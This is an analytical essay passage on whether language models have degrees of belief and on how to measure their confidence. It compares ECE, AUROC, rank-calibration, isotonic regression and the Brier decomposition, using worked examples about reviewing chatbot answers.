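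How many current models this covers depends on what their training rewards. Hofweber and colleagues admit that human raters can reward only what they believe to be true. Herrmann and Levinstein say the same kind of training makes models better at telling users what they want to hear. If raters mostly reward agreeable answers, it is less clear that truth has become a standard for the model's internal states.

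Herrmann and Levinstein also warn against inferring how a system works from what it was trained to do. Natural selection favoured reproduction, yet people track the truth in many areas because doing so was useful. Similarly, a model might track the truth because this helps it predict text. Hofweber and colleagues could accept that and still deny that the model's states should be judged by whether they are true.

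Incoherence in a model trained for truthfulness is also hard to interpret because the model first learned from contradictory text. Its contradictions may show that it failed to be rational or that it learned the text well. Hofweber and colleagues propose training models from scratch on partly artificial text whose degree of incoherence the researchers control. They report that, in related work, a model's probabilities appear to track the incoherence of such text, and they take this to support the view that rational norms affect the model. This seems to be weak evidence, because a model that merely imitated its training text would show the same pattern.

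### Coherence as a condition for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein look for beliefs inside the model. The usual ways of eliciting honest beliefs from people don't carry over, they argue, because a model cannot receive a payment and it is unclear whether it would care about one. They propose four requirements for calling an internal representation belief-like:

- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs.
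- **Coherence:** it roughly obeys the probability axioms, gives paraphrases the same value, and extends to combinations of claims such as "A and B".
- **Uniformity:** researchers can read it in the same way across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on it in producing its output.

All four come in degrees. One argument for coherence is that without it, we can't say what the model believes. If the model strongly accepted "seven is larger than two" but not "two is smaller than or equal to seven", we couldn't attribute a single view on the matter to it.

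On this account, a failed test counts first against the representation the researchers picked out. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined a probe that identified true sentences with more than 80% accuracy. When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. They concluded that the probe had not found a representation of truth, which leaves open whether the model had one elsewhere. They would consider talk of the model's beliefs unhelpful only if no representation met the requirements.

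### How much incoherence is too much

People are incoherent too, but Herrmann and Levinstein reply that people are coherent enough for it to be useful to talk about their beliefs. In the comparison Jhang cites, people made about three times as many conjunction errors as GPT-5. If that many errors do not show that people lack beliefs, GPT-5's errors do not show that it lacks them.

Herrmann and Levinstein set no threshold for "enough", and any single figure would probably be arbitrary. One reasonable test is whether the incoherence changes the predictions or decisions that the credences are supposed to support. Suppose a chatbot should answer a question only if it is more than two-thirds confident that it is right. The table shows two answers for which the chatbot's confidence in the answer and its confidence in the negation add up to 1.10.

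| | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence that it is right | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Stated confidence that it is wrong | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Confidence implied by the denial | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Decision | Answer either way | Depends on which number one uses |

The same amount of incoherence is harmless for the first answer but not the second. By this test, small errors, such as Jev's on negations or the typical ones in Dies and colleagues' probe estimates, would matter mainly for claims near a threshold. The much larger errors in Qwen's token probabilities would leave many more decisions unsettled.

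The comparison with people is limited because we also infer people's beliefs from what they choose and do, so their incoherent answers to a psychologist are only a small part of the evidence. If a model's answers are nearly all the evidence we have, incoherence in them counts more heavily against attributing beliefs to it. Models that carry out long tasks with tools provide more behaviour to interpret than the text generators Herrmann and Levinstein described in 2024, although it can still be unclear what such a model is trying to achieve.

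### Comparativism and the ratio objection

Some of these violations would matter less if confidence had no numerical values. Comparativism is the view that confidence consists in an ordering, and that numbers are only a convenient way to describe it. Stefánsson (2016) argues that comparative beliefs are primitive and psychologically real, whereas numerical degrees of belief are not. On his view, the basic norm of probabilism therefore applies to comparative beliefs and does not require numerical degrees of belief to obey the probability axioms.

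For a comparativist, a model that states 0.6 for a claim and 0.5 for its negation may have a confidence ordering that probabilities can represent, and only describe it with badly chosen numbers. A cycle in the ordering, or a conjunction ranked above one of its parts, would still be a fault in the confidence itself.

The main objection is that people seem to have more than an ordering. Someone can be twice as confident in one claim as in another, but an ordering often leaves such ratios open, as described earlier. *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* gives an example with three states, which could be the three world's fair years:

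| | Ana | Ben | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 3/6 | 4/8 | 5/10 |
| 1900 | 2/6 | 3/8 | 4/10 |
| 1878 | 1/6 | 1/8 | 1/10 |
| Confidence in 1900 relative to 1878 | 2 times | 3 times | 4 times |

All three people rank all eight propositions in the same order. If confidence is only this ordering, they do not differ in confidence, and it makes no sense to say that only Ana is exactly twice as confident in 1900 as in 1878.

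A comparativist can reply by translating ratios into further comparisons. Being twice as confident in A as in B means being as confident in A as in "C or D", where C and D are mutually exclusive and you are as confident in each as in B. Suppose the three people also consider a fair draw with six tickets. Ana is as confident in 1878 as in "ticket 1 wins", and as confident in 1900 as in "ticket 1 or ticket 2 wins". Ben and Cal are less confident in 1878 than in "ticket 1 wins", so their orderings differ from Ana's once the tickets are included.

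This reply works if the agent's ordering is rich enough, and it depends on additivity. If a model's confidence in "C or D" is not regularly related to its confidence in C and in D, a tie with "C or D" does not show that the model is twice as confident. The reply also does not explain ratios for an agent that has made only the comparisons in the smaller ordering.

### What preferences can add

*The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* argues that preferences can fix ratios that the ordering leaves open. Each of the three people is as confident that the date is 1889 as that it isn't, so a bet on the date is like a bet on a fair coin. Suppose a bet gives Ana the best prize if the date is 1889 and the worst prize otherwise. If she is indifferent between this bet and a middle prize for certain, the middle prize is halfway in value between the other two. Comparisons like this establish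 a scale of prizes equally spaced in value.

Ana would want a prize of two units on 1878 in exchange for a prize of one unit on 1900, while Ben would want three units and Cal four. These exchange rates match the ratios of their credences, even though their confidence orderings are identical.

The paper compares confidence with density. Combining two identical blocks doubles the mass and the volume but leaves the density unchanged, so combining blocks cannot explain what "twice as dense" means. The phrase makes sense because of how density relates to mass and volume. Likewise, "twice as confident" may make sense partly because of how confidence affects preferences.

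A comparativist could add conditional comparisons, such as whether 1878, given that it was 1878 or 1900, is as likely as 1900 is overall. Ana would say yes and Ben no. But Ben and Cal agree on every conditional comparison among these propositions, so such comparisons don't explain their ratios. A comparativist could also suppose that everyone has a richer ordering that includes tickets or coin tosses. The paper replies that this supposition needs independent support, because preferences already explain the ratios.

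That reply is less persuasive for language models. A researcher can easily ask a model about lottery tickets, although its answers may be judgments it forms only when asked. It is much less clear that a model has preferences. Critics of preference-based accounts make a similar point about people by imagining a Zen monk who has degrees of confidence but no preferences. Elliott's *Betting against the Zen Monk* defends such accounts against this objection. If the objection succeeds, a model without preferences could still have an ordering, and perhaps even credences, but no choice between bets would reveal them.

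### What would count as a model's ordinal confidence

These accounts identify a model's confidence ordering with different things:

| Account of confidence | The model's confidence ordering |
|---|---|
| Probability of assent | The order of its assent ratios, even if no probability function fits it |
| Belief-like internal representation | The order in which that representation ranks claims, if it meets the four requirements well enough |
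| Comparativism | Its comparative beliefs, from which any numbers derive |
| Confidence tied to preference | The order that best fits its choices between bets, if it has preferences |

Keeling and Street could accept that any of these orderings exists, but they would want evidence that it tracks a mental state before calling it the model's confidence.

The accounts can disagree about a single comparison. Suppose a chatbot writes that it is surer of the tower's opening date than of its height, but its assent ratios are 0.80 for the date and 0.90 for the height. By Hofweber and colleagues' definition, it is surer of the height, so its written comparison is wrong. A comparativist could treat the written comparison as evidence of a comparative belief but need not accept it, since reports of beliefs can be mistaken. On a preference-based account, one would let the chatbot choose whether to be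 rewarded for being right about the date or about the height, with the same reward for each. This test requires some reason to think the chatbot wants the reward.

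## How ranked confidence compares with numerical calibration

A user can tell from a confidence ordering which of two answers to trust more, but not how often either kind of answer is right. Calibrated numbers give that frequency.

### Changing the numbers without changing the order

Suppose a chatbot gives ten answers. It states a confidence of 0.95 for five of them, of which four are right, and 0.90 for the other five, of which one is right. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.15 in the first group and by 0.70 in the second, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is

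(5 × 0.15 + 5 × 0.70) / 10 = 0.425

AUROC compares each of the five right answers with each of the five wrong ones. In these 25 pairs, the right answer has the higher confidence 16 times, the lower confidence once, and the same confidence 8 times. A tie counts as half, so AUROC is (16 + 4)/25 = 0.80.

Replacing 0.95 with 0.8 and 0.90 with 0.2 keeps every answer in the same order, so AUROC is still 0.80, but ECE falls to 0. Replacing every number with 0.5 also gives an ECE of 0, because half of the ten answers are right, but it makes every pair a tie.

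| Confidence in the two groups | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.90 | 0.425 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |

Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026) state in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* that any strictly increasing relabelling of confidence values, which preserves their order and never merges two of them, leaves every ranking-based measure unchanged. But ECE changes with the labels.

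An ECE of 0 is therefore weak evidence that a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Matta and colleagues point out that ECE also depends on the mix of questions. The constant confidence of 0.5 has no error over all ten answers, but it is off by 0.3 within each group of five. Calibration also doesn't guarantee coherence, since a model that gave 0.5 to each of three competing answers would break the addition rule.

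### Rank-calibration

A researcher may want to know whether higher confidence goes with higher accuracy at every level, without caring about the numbers. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, call a measure that has this property rank-calibrated. To calculate the rank-calibration error (RCE), one takes each answer and finds two shares:

- the share of all answers with at least as much confidence
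- the share of all answers whose confidence level is at least as accurate

RCE is the average absolute difference between the two. Suppose a chatbot uses each of four phrases for ten answers:

| Phrase | Correct answers | Share with at least this confidence | Share at least as accurate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 9 of 10 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Very likely | 5 of 10 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
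| Probably | 6 of 10 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Possibly | 3 of 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The RCE is 0.125, because "very likely" ranks above "probably" but is right less often.

Unlike ECE, this calculation does not use the numerical values of the confidences. Huang and colleagues prove that when answers are either right or wrong, an RCE of 0 means that some strictly increasing relabelling of the confidences would bring ECE to 0. The confidences of 0.95 and 0.90 in the first example are therefore rank-calibrated, despite their large ECE. Otherwise, a confidence measure can have any combination of RCE and ECE values above 0 and up to one half.

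RCE depends only on whether accuracy rises with confidence, while AUROC also depends on how much it rises. If half the answers have high confidence and are right 52% of the time, and the rest have low confidence and are right 48% of the time, RCE is a perfect 0 but AUROC is only 0.52, where 0.5 is chance.

RCE also works when answers are partly right, whereas AUROC needs a cut-off between right and wrong. Huang and colleagues scored GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to trivia questions by how much their wording overlapped with a reference answer. By AUROC, confidence from token probabilities looked worse than the alternatives when the cut-off was below 0.2, and best when it was above 0.8.

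The measure has a weakness that Huang and colleagues don't discuss. It penalises meaningless distinctions but not the absence of distinctions. If a model spreads its confidence continuously over the scale without any relation to accuracy, RCE is one half. If it gives the same confidence to every answer, both shares are always 1 and RCE is 0. A saturated model could therefore score well by definition. (The estimate that Huang and colleagues compute from data divides answers into equal groups, so for tied answers it would mostly reflect chance differences between the groups.)

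### Turning ranks and words into probabilities

If a researcher knows which of a model's past answers were right, the simplest way to turn a confidence word into a probability is to use the fraction of answers with that word that were right. In the table above, this would give "very likely" 0.50 and "probably" 0.60, which reverses their order.

Isotonic regression prevents such reversals. It goes through the levels in order, and wherever a higher level has a lower share of correct answers than the one below it, it merges the two and gives both their combined share. It repeats this until no reversals remain. Here it would merge "very likely" and "probably", which together have 11 correct answers out of 20:

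| Phrase | Share correct | Probability from isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Very likely | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Probably | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Possibly | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The method needs only an order, so it works for words, numbers and the rankings that pairwise comparisons produce. Another common method, Platt scaling, fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable parameters, a and b:

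probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × score + b))

This needs numerical scores, but when a is positive it never merges two levels and so leaves AUROC unchanged.

Merging can change the measures of order. In the example, it raises AUROC from 0.717 to 0.730 and lowers RCE from 0.125 to 0. Isotonic regression can therefore improve rank-calibration by turning a reversal into a tie. Huang and colleagues' claim that it can't is not quite right, though it holds for strictly increasing relabellings. However, if "very likely" was really the better phrase and did worse by chance, merging discards a real distinction.

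Isotonic regression can work with little labelled data. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, tested open models on mathematics questions and found that it often worked with as few as 50 labelled answers, though the number needed depended on how hard the questions were. *Pinocchio* (2026) describes a program that estimates confidence in other models' answers. With 100 labelled answers per model, isotonic regression reduced the program's ECE from 0.096 to 0.063.

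Relabelling confidence scores cannot separate answers that have the same score. Dey and colleagues imagine a model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.8 and is right 80% of the time. All its errors come from confusing minutes with hours. Its ECE is 0, but finding the errors requires information beyond the confidence score, such as the type of question, which anyone could use to predict them.

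### Why the conversion can fail on a new task

A conversion from words to probabilities describes one collection of questions. Suppose a chatbot says "probably" on both easy and hard questions, and is then right 70% of the time on the easy ones and 20% of the time on the hard ones. If 80% of the "probably" answers in the original collection were to easy questions, the word converts to

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60

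In a new collection where only 20% of the answers are to easy questions, "probably" should convert to 0.30. The old conversion is now off by a factor of two, even though the model is as accurate on each kind of question as before and uses the word in the same way. Statisticians call this change in the mix of questions covariate shift.

Label shift is a different problem, in which the overall share of right answers changes but the chatbot uses each word at the same rate in right answers, and at the same rate in wrong answers, as before. Suppose the chatbot says "probably" in 40% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. If half of all its answers are right, two thirds of the "probably" answers are right. If only a fifth of all its answers are right, one third of the "probably" answers are right.

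The two problems need different corrections. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) explains that one can correct for covariate shift by giving more weight to old questions that resemble the new ones. This works only if the model's accuracy on each kind of question stays the same and the old collection contains every kind of question in the new one. A researcher without labelled answers from the new task can't easily check the first condition.

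Such failures occur. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, described earlier, found that phrases such as "I think" expressed less confidence on harder datasets. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), one way of adjusting token probabilities gave a low ECE on the kind of questions used to fit it, but did worse than the unadjusted probabilities on a different set of mathematics questions. Ma and colleagues found that transfer was often asymmetric, so a conversion that works when moved from one dataset to another may fail in reverse.

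When calibration worsens on a new task, about 100 labelled answers from that task can restore much of it. When the developers of *Pinocchio* tested it on subjects absent from its training, its ECE was 0.271, and Platt scaling with about 100 labels reduced this to 0.050. But the program was also worse at separating right answers from wrong ones on these subjects, and Platt scaling did not restore that ability.

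Dey and colleagues propose a method for tasks that have no labels yet. They train a probe on labelled answers from the old task, use it to predict how likely each new answer is to be right, and fit an isotonic regression to those predictions. The probe's mistakes, even if there are many, don't harm the result if they cancel out among answers with the same confidence. But if its predictions are 0.1 too high at every confidence level, the converted probabilities will also be 0.1 too high, no matter how many new questions the researcher collects.

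### How models use a scale from 0 to 100

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested how the scale affects the confidence a model reports. They asked six models about 3,100 questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. After each answer, the model rated its confidence as a whole number from 0 ("no confidence at all") to 100 ("absolute certainty").

| Model | Commonest value | Share of reports | Accuracy at that value | Share of the three commonest values | Different values used |
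|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85% | 85.3% | 21 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 79% | 78.2% | 28 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 83% | 88.6% | 19 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 76% | 81.5% | 24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 79% | 92.1% | 17 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 71% | 90.3% | 15 |

The three most common values made up between 78.2% and 92.1% of each model's reports, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 available numbers.

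Dai and Wang then changed the top of the scale. To compare the results, they used meta-d′, a measure from psychology. One chooses a threshold for high confidence, finds the share of right answers and the share of wrong answers above it, converts each share to a position on the normal curve, and subtracts the second position from the first. If 84% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones have high confidence, meta-d′ is about 1. They also divided meta-d′ by d′, which in psychology measures how good someone is at the task itself. The table gives averages for the six models and Llama 3 8B.

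| Scale | Meta-d′ | Meta-d′ divided by d′ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 1.34 | 0.70 |
| 0 to 10 | 1.45 | 0.77 |
| 0 to 20 | 1.59 | 0.82 |
| 0 to 50 | 1.49 | 0.77 |
| 0 to 100 | 1.51 | 0.76 |

The scale from 0 to 20 did best on both measures for every model, and ECE was also 0.02 to 0.04 lower than with the scale from 0 to 100. The advantage persisted when Dai and Wang varied the temperature and the prompt wording in smaller tests. One plausible reason is that a scale from 0 to 20 has 21 values, the same as the number of multiples of five from 0 to 100. Between 89% and 97% of the reports on the longer scale were already multiples of five, so the shorter scale removes little that the models were using.

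Raising the bottom of the scale to 20 made little difference, but raising it to 60 made confidence less informative for every model. On a scale from 60 to 100, a report of 90 should mean three quarters of full confidence. The models' reports instead stayed near the top of the scale, and the middle 90% of Qwen3-30B's reports covered only 3.1% of the range.

Unusual ranges didn't remove the preference for round numbers either. On scales such as 0 to 73 and 14 to 86, multiples of five still made up 69% to 83% of reports, although they are only about a fifth of the available numbers. On a scale from 3 to 38, the proportion was 58% to 68%, and between 9% and 21% of reports fell clearly outside the permitted range. Even a scale from 0 to 97 gave slightly worse results than 0 to 100 for every model.

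Dai and Wang attribute models' habit of reporting round numbers to how often such numbers occur in training text. As evidence, they show that Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B put more than 92% of their leading token probability on multiples of five. But a model generates its reports from these probabilities, so the two are bound to match whatever caused the habit.

The case for the 0-to-20 scale has weaknesses. Dai and Wang's d′ and meta-d′ both compare confidence with correctness and differ only in the threshold, so their ratio doesn't correct for ability at the task. The improvement in ECE depends heavily on the choice of bins. The shorter scale reduced GPT-5.2's ECE on the general knowledge questions from 0.082 to 0.054 with bins of equal width, but only from 0.051 to 0.048 with bins that held equal numbers of answers. AUROC doesn't depend on bins, but Dai and Wang report it only for the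 0-to-100 scale.

Some of the published figures are also hard to reconcile. If 68% of Gemini's answers had a confidence of 100, and 79% of those were right, compared with 78% of all its answers, then about two thirds of its wrong answers also had a confidence of 100. Its AUROC could not then be much above 0.6, but Dai and Wang report 0.79. In all six models, accuracy at the most common confidence value falls by exactly four percentage points from general knowledge to mathematics, and by exactly four more from mathematics to misconceptions. Separate measurements would rarely be so regular, so the study's small differences between scales need independent confirmation.

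Two studies confirm the crowding of numerical reports at high values itself. In Ghosh and colleagues' study of small Qwen models, 13,121 of 15,000 numerical reports were 90 or higher. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three other open models gave fewer than 5% of their answers a confidence below 0.5.

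### Whether numerical reports are in effect ordinal labels

A model that mostly rates its confidence as 90, 95 or 100 could be using these numbers much as a person uses "likely", "very likely" and "certain". If so, higher numbers would tend to accompany better answers, but a given number would not correspond to a fixed level of accuracy.

A comparison between two sets of mathematics questions supports this view. After Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to report its confidence more accurately, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder set than on the easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower, so the same reported confidence corresponded to different chances of being right.

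The training had an effect similar to relabelling. It rewarded right answers and subtracted the squared difference between the model's confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). ECE fell, but AUROC did not rise. Wang and colleagues explain that the model shifted its reports among a few dominant values without learning to tell right answers from wrong ones. They also prove that this kind of training changes the probability of a rarely used value very slowly, because the model gets feedback only on the values it tries.

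They obtained better results by first training the model on examples spread evenly over the confidence scale. They repeated the whole procedure with four reporting formats, which permits a rough comparison between numbers and words:

| Format | Levels | AUROC, mathematics | AUROC, other subjects | ECE, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, medium or high | 3 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.16 |
| Whole numbers from 0 to 9 | 10 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.14 |
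| Probabilities in steps of 0.05 | 21 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.12 |
| Probabilities in steps of 0.01 | 101 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.09 |

Numerical confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than the words "low", "medium" and "high" did, so numbers can convey more than those labels. Going from 21 levels to 101 barely improved this separation. It mainly reduced ECE, perhaps because the finer scale let reported confidence match accuracy more closely. Each format had its own training run, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

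We can therefore reasonably treat a model's untrained numerical reports as ordinal labels, and the model regularly uses only a few of them. Training or labelled data from the same task can give the numbers a meaning as probabilities, but labelled data can do that for words too. Numbers still have one advantage over words, because they make miscalibration clear. If answers given 95% confidence are right 85% of the time, the model is miscalibrated, but the same accuracy for answers labelled "very likely" need not be an error, since the phrase could mean 85%.

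### Equal calibration error, unequal resolution

The Brier score takes both calibration and discrimination into account. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, so lower scores are better. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy divided it into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy at each level, so despite its name a low value is good. Resolution is the average squared gap between the accuracy at each level and the overall accuracy. Uncertainty is the overall accuracy multiplied by the overall error rate, and depends only on how many answers are right. For the ten answers at the start of this section, the parts are:

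| Confidence in the two groups | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.90 | 0.256 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.416 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Relabelling the groups as 0.8 and 0.2 removes the reliability term and leaves resolution unchanged. Merging the groups removes the resolution. A constant confidence can have a perfect ECE, but its Brier score is worse than that of the informative labels. For this reason, *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* relies mainly on the Brier score and a similar measure, and uses ECE only as a secondary check.

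Ghosh and colleagues applied this division to three signals: the verbal labels their models chose, a probe of the models' internal states, and agreement among sampled answers. They first used separate questions to adjust each signal to match accuracy. On all the test questions available for each signal, the ECEs were 0.036, 0.037 and 0.043, and the differences could be due to chance. But the available questions differed between signals, so they also compared the signals on the 842 questions for which they had all three.

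| Signal | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal labels | 0.033 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.068 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Verbal labels had the lowest ECE but also the lowest resolution, so choosing a signal by ECE would have selected the least informative one. The probe had almost the same ECE as the verbal labels and 1.6 times their resolution. Agreement among samples had the worst ECE but twice the resolution of the verbal labels, which gave it the best Brier score.

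The models were right on only 28% of these questions, and the adjusted verbal confidence stayed close to the average accuracy. Ghosh and colleagues compare this to a forecaster who always predicts the historical average. Even the resolution of 0.032 may overstate how well the labels separated answers to similar questions, because the adjustment was made separately for each model and set of questions and could therefore reflect which sets were harder without using the labels.

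### Decisions that need a ranking and decisions that need numbers

Suppose a company uses a chatbot to answer 1,000 customer questions, and its staff have time to check 100 of the answers. They should check the 100 in which the chatbot is least confident, and a ranking is enough to identify them. Suppose the chatbot stated a confidence of 0.95 for 900 answers, of which 90% were right, and 0.90 for the other 100, of which 40% were right. Checking the lower group would catch 60 of the 150 errors, whereas a random selection of 100 answers would contain about 15. Correcting the stated confidences to 0.90 and 0.40 would not change which answers the staff check.

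Ties can make a confidence ranking less useful for choosing which answers to check. If a chatbot gave its highest confidence to 68% of its answers, staff with time to check half of all its answers would have to choose some at random.

The company needs numbers to decide how many answers are worth checking. Suppose each check costs $4 and always finds an error if there is one, while an error that reaches a customer costs $20. If p is the probability that an answer is right, checking it is worthwhile when

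(1 − p) × $20 > $4, so when p < 0.8

The table shows the total cost of checks and remaining errors under each policy.

| Confidence in the two groups | Check the lowest 100 | Check every answer below 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.90 | $2,200 | $3,000 |
| 0.90 and 0.40 | $2,200 | $2,200 |
| 0.85 for every answer | $3,100 on average | $3,000 |

With the original numbers, the company checks no answers under the second policy, because both groups are above 0.8. With the calibrated numbers in the second row, it checks the right 100 answers. The constant 0.85 is also calibrated, but the company can't use it to identify those answers.

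If an error cost $50 instead, checking would be worthwhile for any answer with confidence below 0.92. Based on the calibrated numbers, it would then be best to check all 1,000 answers, for $4,000, because checking only the lowest 100 would cost $4,900 in total. Someone with only the ranking couldn't tell that the best number of checks had risen from 100 to 1,000, since the ranking is the same in both situations.

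A decision with a single threshold doesn't require full calibration. The company needs to know only the point in the ranking where accuracy falls below 0.8, which it can estimate by checking a sample of answers at each level. For the same reason, more accurate numbers don't always lead to better decisions, as Dey and colleagues found in their experiments. Correcting 0.95 to 0.90 for the larger group improves the Brier score, but both values are above 0.8, so the company would treat those answers the same way.

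When some errors cost more than others, numbers matter even for choosing which answers to check. Suppose a chatbot is 95% likely to be right about the dose of a medicine, where an error would cost $1,000, and 50% likely to be right about a restaurant's opening hours, where an error would cost $10. The expected losses are $50 and $5, so staff with time for one check should check the dose, even though the chatbot is more confident about it. To compare these losses, staff need to know that an error about the restaurant is ten times as likely, but a ranking shows only that it is more likely.
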